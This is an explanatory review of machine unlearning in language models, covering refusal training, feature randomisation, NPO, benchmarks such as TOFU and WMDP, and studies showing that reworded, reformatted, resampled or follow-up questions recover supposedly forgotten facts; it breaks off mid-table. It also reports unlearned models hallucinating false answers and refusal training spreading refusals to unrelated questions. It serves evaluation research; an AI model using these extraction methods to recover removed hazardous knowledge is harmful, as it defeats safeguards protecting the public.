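# Robustness of machine unlearning to reformulated and repeated queries

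## What is machine unlearning, and how do refusal training and feature randomisation attempt it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer gives out chosen information but otherwise works as before. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, such as models that label images, and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn facts from text and can repeat them. Two datasets define an unlearning task. The forget set holds the data or facts the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds those the model should keep. If the task is to forget one novelist, the forget set might consist of twenty questions and answers about her life, and the retain set of similar questions and answers about other novelists.

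Privacy law originally motivated much of the work on machine unlearning. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes a "right to be forgotten", which Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, expect to be invoked by the kind of private person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article but about whom a model can still answer questions. Copyright raises a similar problem, because models can reproduce protected passages from their training text. Developers also want to keep models from giving out dangerous knowledge. They usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found ways around that training. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, therefore argue for removing the hazardous knowledge itself, since a model without it stays safe even when its refusals fail. They acknowledge that much of the same knowledge, especially in computer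 security, also helps defenders, so they suggest offering the unlearned model to the public and the unrestricted one to approved professionals.

### The retrained model as the standard

The most direct way to make a model forget is to train it again from scratch without the forget set. Researchers commonly use this retrained model as the standard of comparison. Maini and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of unlearning as a model that is indistinguishable from one trained only on the retain set.

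Developers of large models seldom retrain, however. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) points out that retraining becomes more expensive as the dataset and the network grow. Every new deletion request would also mean paying that expense again. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds that in a corpus gathered from the whole web, it is hard to find every passage related to one person. Developers therefore use approximate methods, which adjust the finished model by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a small dataset.

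Maini and colleagues used invented facts to approximate a retrained model with little compute. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write question-and-answer biographies of 200 fictional authors, and fine-tuned two small open models on all the biographies. Because no other training text mentions these authors, a fresh copy of the same model, fine-tuned only on the authors in the retain set, can stand in for a retrained model.

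A model that was never trained on the data is an awkward ideal for unlearning because it may invent answers. Yuan and colleagues asked such a model about fictional authors absent from its training data, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, judged its replies to 74% of the questions to be hallucinations, or plausible but false answers. Asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model said the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In the author's biography, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. An unlearned model could match this behaviour exactly and still spread falsehoods about a real person who had asked to be forgotten. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend that unlearned models avoid the subject or show plain ignorance of it, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classes invented answers about forgotten material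 as dishonest. Behaving as if the data had never been there and admitting ignorance are thus different goals, and the methods below do not all aim at the same one.

### The unlearning objective

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of these steps:

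$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the training answer a high probability.

For unlearning, developers minimise a sum of two losses. Gu and colleagues write the general form as

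$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(x,y;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[\mathcal{L}_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

where $D_F$ is the forget set, $D_R$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over examples. The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is what mainly distinguishes one method from another. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is usually either plain cross-entropy on retain-set answers or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between the new model's predictions and the original's. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting the developer will give up to protect everything else.

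A retain loss protects other knowledge only partially. Maini and colleagues used one when they unlearned 5% of their invented authors from the open model Llama-2-7B, and measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. As the overlap fell on the forget set, it also dropped sharply on the other invented authors. It fell less on real authors and barely changed on general facts, so the damage was worst on the material closest to the forget set.

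### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to say "I don't know", or to decline in some other way, when it meets a forget-set question. Maini and colleagues drew the replies from a stock of 100 such phrases. With $D_{\text{IDK}}$ for that stock, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F,\;y\sim D_{\text{IDK}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

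This is ordinary cross-entropy with refusals in place of the true answers. The formula doesn't include the true answer, and Yuan and colleagues observed that such training has little effect on its probability. A closely related method, based on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, uses the refusal as the better reply and the true answer as the worse one.

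Refusals also spread to questions the model should still answer, because forget-set and retain-set questions look so much alike. Yuan and colleagues designed an "answer preservation" loss against this. For a retain-set question $x$ with true answer $y$ and a sampled refusal $y'$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

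where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss grows as the refusal gains on the true answer, so training pushes the one down and the other up. The combination with refusal training goes by the name IDK+AP. In a trial on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 real people to forget, refusal training with a plain cross-entropy retain loss brought the utility score on other, similar people from 0.61 to zero. IDK+AP kept it at 0.53. (The score is a harmonic mean of several measures, so a zero on any one of them pulls it to zero.)

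### Feature randomisation

In feature randomisation, the developer makes the model's internal activations or predictions uninformative on forget-set text, without prescribing what the model should say.

The best-known method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced. As text passes through the layers of a language model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. RMU picks one layer and trains the model until the activations for forget-set text all lie near a single random vector. Dang and colleagues give the full loss as

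$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\big\|h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)-c\,u\big\|_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_R}\big\|h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)-h^{(l)}_{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

In the first term, $h^{(l)}_\theta(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$, $u$ is a fixed random vector of length one, and $c$ is a number that scales it. Minimising the squared distance moves forget-set activations towards the target $c\,u$. The second term, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the activations for retain-set text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. After training, later layers receive much the same noise whatever the forget-set text was about. According to Dang and colleagues' analysis, this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. They also found that when the activations are longer than $c$, the first term fails to converge,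 which weakens RMU in the middle and later layers. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts $c$ to the length of the activations.

RMU needs only running text, whereas refusal training needs questions to refuse. To compare the methods on biology documents, Gu and colleagues first had to use another language model to rewrite the documents as questions and answers. RMU also trained much faster, taking about 4 minutes on two graphics processors, while IDK+AP took about 211.

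Entropy maximisation intervenes at the other end, in the predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and it is highest when every token is equally likely. Yuan and colleagues take a model with random parameters as their ideal here, in place of the retrained model, on the grounds that it contains no knowledge of the forget set and its behaviour is easy to specify: it guesses evenly. Their loss is

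$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\|\,\mathcal{U}_K\big)\right]$$

where $P_t$ is the predicted distribution for token $t$, $T$ now counts the tokens of question and answer together, and $\mathcal{U}_K$ gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/K$. Because $\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\mathcal{U}_K)=\log K-H(P_t)$, with $H$ for entropy, minimising the loss is the same as maximising entropy. With cross-entropy on the retain set added, the method is called ME+GD. In the trial with 20 real people it kept a utility of 0.49 and raised the forgetting score, which runs from zero to one, from 0.30 to 0.93. Gu and colleagues group ME+GD with RMU, although it works on the model's predictions and constrains the internal features only indirectly.

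### Gradient ascent and NPO

A third family of methods directly lowers the probability of the true answer. Gradient ascent does this by maximising the ordinary training loss on the forget set. This process is unbounded and can ruin the model altogether, which is known as catastrophic collapse. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a "drop-in fix", NPO, which keeps DPO's worse replies and discards the better ones. With $r=p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability under the original model, the loss is $\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. This factor starts at one and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the updates weaken. In the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor stays at one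 and NPO becomes gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also notes.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from four public benchmarks. TOFU, the set of 200 invented authors, tests whether a model can forget 2, 10 or 20 of them, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto test bed of the field. Its main forgetting score compares the probabilities a model gives to wrong and right answers, such as "Romance" and the correct "Historical Fiction" for the genre of the fictional Carmen Montenegro. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios follow the same distribution in the unlearned model as in the stand-in for a retrained one. On the smallest forget set, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried passed this test.

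*RWKU* (2024) uses 200 famous people as its unlearning targets. Its 13,131 test items include fill-in-the-blank and question-and-answer probes. The models learned about these people in their original training, which makes the test more realistic than TOFU, but retraining a model without that data for comparison would be too expensive.

According to *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024), the material to forget in *MUSE* (2024) is either news articles or a series of books. GPT-4 wrote the *MUSE* questions from excerpts and was told to make sure that common knowledge was not enough to answer them.

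WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so an unlearned model should score close to 25%, the result of blind guessing. A score far below that would be odd, because avoiding the right option requires some information about which one it is. Researchers still use the benchmark with RMU as a baseline, for example in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), which uses subject papers as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set.

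### From probabilities to answers

A model's probabilities do not yet make an answer. A decoding rule has to pick one token at a time, and the same unlearned model can look quite different under different rules. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature $T$ has reshaped them:

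$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Suppose an unlearned model gives 90% to the first token of a refusal, 5% to the first token of the true answer, and spreads the rest over thousands of others. Greedy decoding will never show the true answer. Sampling will start the true answer in about one attempt in twenty at $T=1$, and about three in a thousand at $T=0.5$. Some systems also apply a top-$p$ cut-off, which drops the least probable tokens before sampling.

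*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) objects that the standard benchmarks rely almost entirely on greedy decoding, while chat products commonly sample. Greedy tests can miss leakage, which occurs when forget-set information appears in an unlearned model's output. Maini and colleagues had already warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which the greedy answer becomes wrong but the true answer keeps its old probability.

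### Three ways of asking again

Unlearned models often change their answers when a question is repeated. One way to repeat a question is to reformulate it, which means changing it in any way that leaves the correct answer the same, such as rewording it, translating it or putting it in a new format. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses the example of the novelist Stephen King's birth year. A tester can ask for the year directly, leave a blank for it in a sentence, or list it among several options, in which case the model has to answer with a letter instead of the year. Greedy decoding is enough for such a test and has one advantage over sampling, which is that any difference between the answers must come from the wording.

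In resampling, the tester sends the same prompt several times, each time in a fresh conversation, and draws a new random answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues sent a MUSE question 64 times, asking which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. Resampling would be pointless under greedy decoding, because the model would give the same answer each time.

Follow-up asking stays within one conversation. When a model declined a question, Gu and colleagues asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and requested a yes or a no. The model's refusal is then part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Resampling cannot reproduce that condition because each sample starts a new conversation, so a model might decline in a hundred new conversations and still abandon its refusal at the second turn of every one.

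## How do answers change when a question is reworded or reformatted?

A tester can ask for Stephen King's birth year (1947) directly, paraphrase the question ("What is Stephen King's year of birth?"), leave a blank for the year, or list it among several options. A model that had lost the fact should do badly on all four versions. Ye and colleagues observed that a model unlearned on question-and-answer pairs can fail the direct question and still get the blank or the multiple-choice item right. They call this form-dependent bias, meaning that how much a model seems to have forgotten depends on how closely the test resembles the material used for unlearning.

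Doshi and Stickland found in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) that simple rewordings of benchmark questions could bring back correct answers. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (2024), Joshi and colleagues converted TOFU's questions about invented authors into other formats and argued that testing in a single format cannot show whether a model has forgotten.

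### Forgetting that stays with one format

Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT to measure the effect. It covers 200 famous people in four formats: direct questions, fill-in-the-blank items, multiple-choice items, and questions that the model must answer one character at a time. A model normally produces a common word as one or two tokens, so spelling out the same answer takes different tokens. ORT contains no paraphrases, but its multiple-choice items test the same facts as its fill-in-the-blank items, and its spelled-out answers test the same facts as its direct questions, so only the format differs within each pair.

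The score is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $a$ to a question $q$, compared before and after unlearning:

$$\text{fall}=1-\frac{\bar p_{\text{unlearned}}(a\mid q)}{\bar p_{\text{original}}(a\mid q)}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average probability of the right answer across the questions in one format. For direct questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct originally had an average of 46.06%. Refusal training reduced this to 19.29%, a relative fall of 58.12%.

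Ye and colleagues compared refusal training and the related DPO, which both use questions and answers as training data, with gradient ascent and NPO, which use running text about the person. The table shows the drops for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the forget set, with those on the retain set in brackets.

| Method | Direct question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Spelled-out answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
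| Refusal training | 58.12% (48.11%) | 34.03% (29.11%) | 5.67% (5.29%) | 19.23% (13.91%) |
| DPO | 48.89% (33.03%) | 27.32% (20.42%) | 4.45% (1.20%) | 11.63% (6.07%) |
| Gradient ascent | 42.47% (8.43%) | 48.95% (20.98%) | 20.03% (8.35%) | 14.62% (4.22%) |
| NPO | 46.81% (6.35%) | 53.37% (21.27%) | 19.63% (6.92%) | 17.33% (5.32%) |

Refusal training and DPO work best on direct questions, less well on fill-in-the-blank questions, and have almost no effect on multiple-choice questions. After refusal training, the model still gave the correct letter an average probability of 67.43%, down from 71.48%. Ye and colleagues call this cross-task transfer failure, because the forgetting does not transfer from the trained format to others.

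Gradient ascent and NPO have a different weakness. They work about equally well on direct and fill-in-the-blank questions, but much worse when the answer uses tokens absent from the unlearning text, such as option letters or single characters. This pattern is called unseen token generalisation failure. According to Ye and colleagues, training made "1947" less likely near King's name but didn't affect the option letter that stands for it.

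A fall of 5.67% is small for either multiple-choice or written-out answers, but the percentages are not quite comparable between the two. With four options, a model with no information about King would still give the correct letter a probability of 25% on average. Complete forgetting would therefore lower the multiple-choice figure by only about 65%, whereas the probability of a written-out answer can fall nearly to zero.

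On direct questions, refusal training lowered the probability of correct answers by 58% for the people the model was meant to forget and by 48% for people it should still know about. Ye and colleagues also saw the model refuse questions unrelated to its targets. It seems to have learned in part to refuse questions of a certain form, whoever they are about. Results on general benchmarks fit this reading. Refusal training and DPO had little effect on MMLU and TruthfulQA, which are multiple-choice tests, but significantly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers. A developer who checks for side effects only with multiple-choice tests would therefore miss most of the damage.

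Results on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, were less regular. DPO did slightly better on blanks (38.07%) than on direct questions (36.23%), although blanks are further from its training format. On spelled-out answers, NPO lowered performance by 79.51% on the forget set but also by 71.56% on the retain set, so the model had largely lost the ability to spell out answers about anyone. On multiple choice, NPO did little damage to the retain set but also achieved little forgetting (3.50%). Forgetting therefore depends on format in both models, but the ordering of formats for refusal training and DPO holds only in Llama.

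In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that accepts images. They used photographs of ten celebrities, three of them in the forget set. They asked who was in the picture in the original wording, in paraphrase and as a discriminative question, which asks the model to confirm something instead of giving a name. For example, a discriminative question might ask whether a certain object appears in the image.

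Their forgetting score is one minus the accuracy on the forget set, so a lower score means the model identifies the person more often. They chose only celebrities whom the original model had recognised in more than 400 of 500 pictures, so the original model's score on the open question is roughly 0.2 or less. In their survey of methods, Lin and colleagues note that retraining only the vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, tends to work better on discriminative questions than adjusting the whole model. A model can thus still match a face to one of the names offered when it can no longer produce the name itself.

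Scores on open and yes-or-no questions have to be read differently, though. On open questions, a forgetting score of 0.5 means that the model named the right person in half of the pictures, which is hard to do by luck. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses blindly would also score 0.5. A drop from 0.95 on open questions to 0.5 on yes-or-no questions could therefore come from recovered knowledge or from guessing, and only a score closer to zero would rule out guessing.

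### New wordings of the same question

Reformatting a question also changes the kind of answer the model has to give. Paraphrasing is a milder test because the reworded question still calls for the same answer in the same form.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, start from the question of what a model should lose along with a single fact. Suppose the forget set contains the question "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" with the answer Prince William. Their benchmark, UGBench, covers four kinds of neighbouring question:

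- a rewording, such as "Which person is Prince Charles's son?"
- the same question with another name for its subject, Charles Philip Arthur George
- the reversed relation, which asks who Prince William's father is
- a question one step further on, such as the birthday of Prince Charles's son

Only the rewording and the change of name are reformulations, because their correct answer is still Prince William. The other questions are about different facts that follow from the first or depend on it. A model that names William's father has retained a fact that unlearning arguably should have removed, but this does not make its answers about Charles's son inconsistent.

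Wang and colleagues applied 13 unlearning methods to two open models, with 1.3 and 7 billion parameters. The questions came from TOFU, the Harry Potter books and ZsRE, a dataset normally used to test edits to single facts. They report that forgetting consistently failed to generalise beyond the exact expressions in the forget set. The unlearned models could also still give the right answer in other words, which a check for the original phrase would miss. One of the methods, which the paper lists as DPO, is refusal training, because its formula contains only the "I don't know" reply and no worse answer to compare it with.

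Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested more directly whether unlearning carries over to new wordings. They collected claims from scientific papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5 write eight questions about each, two in each of four formats. The formats were multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and assertion–reason, in which the model judges a statement, a proposed reason for it, and whether the reason explains the statement. They then divided the questions into two sets, used one to make the model unlearn the claims, and tested it on both.

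For computer science, the material came to 170 claims from 76 papers, with 536 questions in each set. The main model was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, chosen because Dolma, an open text collection that served to train OLMo models, contains the papers. Before unlearning, it answered 94.21% of the first set and 89.17% of the second exactly right. Paul and colleagues then used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set. After unlearning on the first set, accuracy there fell to 58.20%. On the second set it was 88.24%, less than one point lower than before. The breakdown by format shows where the errors came from:

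| Format | Errors on the wordings used for unlearning | Errors on new wordings |
|---|---|---|
| True/false | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Assertion–reason | 50.6% | 17.6% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 38.6% | 17.3% |
| Multiple choice | 15.2% | 6.5% |

The true/false row is the least trustworthy evidence that forgetting is tied to wording, though it looks the most striking. A model that had lost a claim would guess and be wrong about half the time, but the error rate here is 67.3%. In the example that Paul and colleagues print, one statement gives the claim correctly and the other distorts it, so the right answers are "True" and "False". If the two sets tend to divide that way, a model that had merely learned to reply "False" would do badly on one set and perfectly on the other. This objection applies less to the fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice rows, where the gap between old and new wordings is smaller.

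The second set was also harder before unlearning, so unlearning did not cause some of its errors. With NPO and a retain loss, the pattern reversed for fill-in-the-blank questions, with 19.7% errors on the wordings used for unlearning and 27.6% on the new ones. Comparing the results with the original model's accuracy on each whole set is therefore safer than comparing the columns, and it supports the main finding for OLMo that unlearning barely changed accuracy on the new wordings.

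Multiple-choice questions can also be reformulated by shuffling the options. Paul and colleagues took ten questions with four options each and tried all 24 orders, which made 240 versions. OLMo answered 227 of them correctly before unlearning and 114 (47.5%) afterwards, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The total does not show whether the model got about half of the questions wrong regardless of order or changed its answer to the same question as the order changed. Paul and colleagues interpret the result as a weaker ability to retrieve the information consistently.

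Forgetting did extend to new wordings in some of their other trials. They used NPO with a retain loss to remove claims in retracted papers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 84.61% to 33.07% on the questions used in training and from 76.15% to 12.82% on unseen ones. Claims from medical papers gave a similar result. The model also lost general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 64.75 to 51.05 in the trial with retracted papers and to 47.29 in the medical one. The trials with the clearest transfer to new wordings also did the most harm to general knowledge.

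Papers whose claims produced errors in both question sets tended to have fewer citations than papers whose claims produced errors only in the set used for unlearning. Paul and colleagues suggest that widely discussed claims appear in many texts a model is trained on, so one round of unlearning is less likely to affect every wording. Most of their comparisons fit this explanation, but citation counts are only a rough proxy for how often a claim occurs in training text. In a small trial with 50 open-ended computer science questions, gradient difference raised the average loss on the correct answers from 1.39 to 2.59, so some of the effect extends to questions outside the four formats.

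### Comparison with a model that never had the facts

A model that has never seen a fact can sometimes give a partly correct answer to a reworded question about it, because the question may contain much of the answer or the fact may be easy to guess. To judge whether a reply reveals leftover knowledge, a tester needs to know how well a model retrained without the fact would answer the same prompt.

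*Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares five types of prompt on TOFU's largest forget set, which has 400 questions about 20 invented authors. The original prompt is the TOFU question unchanged, such as one asking for the full name of an author who writes about leadership and was born in Taipei on a given date. The paraphrase rewords that question. Indirect prompts ask about the author in general ("Tell me about Hsiao Yun-Hwa"), clue prompts turn the question into something to complete, and extraction prompts ask the model to reproduce the exact answer or make its best guess. Each question has one original, one paraphrase and three versions of each other type, which makes 11 prompts per question and 4,400 replies per model.

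The test reports the share of replies that contain the correct answer, either word for word or in a known variant, and ROUGE-L recall, which measures from zero to one how much of the correct answer appears in the reply in the same order. The table gives averages over the five types, and its last column gives ROUGE-L recall for extraction prompts alone. SimNPO is NPO without the comparison to the original model. PDU is designed to forget as much as possible while keeping damage to the retain set within a fixed limit.

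| Model | Exact answers | Overlap | Overlap on extraction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 9.27% | 0.445 | 0.589 |
| Retrained model | 0.32% | 0.304 | 0.360 |
| SimNPO | 5.38% | 0.414 | 0.530 |
| RMU | 0.62% | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| PDU | 0.35% | 0.230 | 0.301 |
| NPO | 0.00% | 0.268 | 0.311 |
| Cascade | 0.10% | 0.043 | 0.070 |

Exact answers are a crude measure here, since even the original model, fine-tuned on all the biographies, gave them in only 9.27% of cases. Yu and colleagues note that NPO never gave an exact answer but still reached an overlap of 0.268, which they take as a sign of partial recovery. That reading is doubtful because the retrained model, which had no access to the forget set, scored higher, at 0.304. A model can get an overlap of about 0.3 by writing a plausible sentence about an author it was not trained on.

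RMU, the only feature-randomisation method in the table, also scores close to the retrained model on overlap, but it gave exact answers more often. On extraction prompts, it did so in 18 of 1,200 replies (1.50%), compared with 6 of 1,200 (0.50%) for the retrained model. This is a faint sign of leakage. SimNPO clearly fails on all of these measures, with scores close to those of the original model.

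Cascade, Yu and colleagues' own method, acts on both a model's internal activations and the probability of the answer. Its overlap of 0.043 is by far the lowest, making it the best result in the table for keeping the answer from appearing. But that overlap is too low to match a retrained model, because Cascade's replies resemble the correct answers much less than an uninformed model's guesses do.

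The indirect prompts also give information away, because they contain the author's name, which Yu and colleagues take from the correct answer. When the original question asks for that name, a model can increase its overlap with the correct answer just by repeating the prompt. The averages combine all five prompt types, so a model that leaked on clue prompts but not on paraphrases could get the same average as one that did the opposite. The table therefore shows how much leaks over a range of prompts, but little about how much answers to one question vary with its form.

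None of the models in this comparison had undergone refusal training, but Yu and colleagues trained one separately. It did well on TOFU's usual questions, with an overlap of only 0.034, but the correct answers still had an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.95 before unlearning. Together with Ye and colleagues' results, this makes refusal training the method with the most obvious gap between the answers the usual question elicits and those another format might elicit. There is less evidence on feature randomisation, and RMU's results on TOFU are fairly reassuring about rewording.

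### What the tests vary and what they hold fixed

All of these tests use few wordings. ORT has four formats and no paraphrases, Yu and colleagues use one paraphrase for each question, and the scientific test has two questions per format for each claim. This is enough to estimate how often forgetting fails on average over hundreds of facts, but not to show that any particular fact is unrecoverable, since the next paraphrase may elicit a fact that the previous one didn't.

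Language models also wrote most of the alternative versions of the questions. Wang and colleagues used the paraphrases that come with TOFU, and had GPT-4 rephrase the Harry Potter questions with a single standard instruction. The results are usually complete, grammatical questions about as long as the originals. Chatbot users also write fragments, misspell names and mix languages. None of the five benchmarks lists translation among its formats.

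A rewriting model can also change the question by accident. The original question about the author from Taipei gives the date of birth as 05/11/1991, which could be 5 November or 11 May, but the paraphrase specifies November. If a model failed on the new version, the tester could not be sure whether the wording or a different date caused the failure.

The studies also do not vary decoding, the way an answer is chosen from the model's probabilities. Ye and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so their results do not depend on a decoding rule but also do not show what a user would see. Yu and colleagues use the same decoding settings for every method and collect one reply to each prompt. Unless the decoding is greedy, two wordings can then produce different answers by chance, even if the model gives each possible answer the same probability under both.

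## What appears when the identical question is sampled many times?

Ji-Yeon Park, one of TOFU's invented authors, writes books about leadership. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked a model that had undergone NPO what field her books focus on. A single sampled answer gave geology, but the most revealing of 128 answers to the same question gave leadership.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled 1,024 answers to one TOFU question from each of several unlearned models. They found that models with identical greedy scores could have very different distributions of sampled answers. Greedy decoding could have missed these differences because it never shows an answer that comes a close second.

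### Leak@k and its estimator

Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this kind of leakage with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ independent answers to one question:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\Big]$$

Here $S_j$ is a score from zero to one for how much answer $j$ reveals. It can come from any test of a single answer, such as overlap with the correct answer. At $k=1$, leak@k is the ordinary average score. A benchmark's leak@k is the average over its questions.

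With a yes/no score, each answer to a given question leaks with some fixed probability $p$. All $k$ answers are clean with probability $(1-p)^k$, so leak@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$. The tester doesn't know $p$, so leak@k has to be estimated. One way is to draw exactly $k$ answers and record whether any leaks. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, since it can only be zero or one for each question.

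A steadier method is to draw a larger number $n$ of answers, count the $c$ that leak, and work out what share of all possible groups of $k$ would include a leak. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such groups, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them consist entirely of clean answers. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. If a tester picks $k$ of the $n$ answers at random, they are still $k$ independent answers from the model, so they are all clean with probability $(1-p)^k$. The fraction in the formula is the chance that all $k$ are clean given the $n$ answers the tester drew, so its average over all the answers the tester might have drawn is also $(1-p)^k$.

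If one of five sampled answers leaks and $k=2$, six of the ten possible pairs avoid the leaking answer, so the estimate is $1-6/10=0.4$. Substituting the observed leak rate of 0.2 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^2$ gives 0.36 instead. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so an overestimate of $p$ raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

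For graded scores, the estimate of leak@k is the average of the highest scores in every possible group of k answers. Three answers with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 form three pairs, whose highest scores are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of leak@2 is about 0.77.

### Why the average rate is not enough

Suppose every answer to every forget-set question has a 2% chance of leaking. After 64 answers to one question, the chance of at least one leak (leak@64) is $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. If instead half of the questions leak 4% of the time and the other half never leak, the average is still 2%, but leak@64 averages only about 46% because it is 93% for the leaky half and zero for the rest. Two models with the same average leak rate can therefore differ widely under repeated sampling, and a developer cannot tell from that average alone whether a few facts are exposed or nearly all of them.

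An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. On TOFU, the NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of sampled answers. These rates are close because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The 81% of questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples on average, while the questions that had leaked under greedy decoding did so in only 62.4%.

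Leakage also varied widely between questions, with some leaking readily and others seldom or never. Eight samples exposed 48% of the answers, and 128 exposed 75%. If every question had leaked at the average rate, eight samples would have exposed about 84% and 128 practically all of them.

### Results on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Reisizadeh and colleagues presented this work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. For TOFU, they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the largest forget set. They drew 200 answers to each of its 400 questions, or 80,000 per model, and calculated leak@k for $k$ from 1 to 128. Generating the answers took about ten minutes and scoring them took about half an hour, so time is not a major obstacle on a model of this size.

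They avoided scoring TOFU by overlap because most of a correct answer there repeats the question. A reply that gave Carmen Montenegro's genre as fantasy rather than historical fiction scored 0.8 for overlap, although it revealed nothing. They used an entailment score instead, which is one if a separate language model judges that the reply implies the correct answer and zero otherwise.

The table gives results at a temperature of 1 with no top-$p$ cut-off. BLUR-NPO treats forgetting and retaining as two linked optimisation problems instead of adding their losses, and LoUK is designed to change relatively few parameters. NPO+ENT is NPO with a penalty on varied answers, an idea from Scholten and colleagues.

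| Model | k=1 | k=8 | k=64 | k=128 | Growth γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.844 | 0.886 | 0.359 |
| Retrained model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.155 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.293 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.229 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.692 | 0.745 | 0.223 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.496 | 0.552 | 0.135 |
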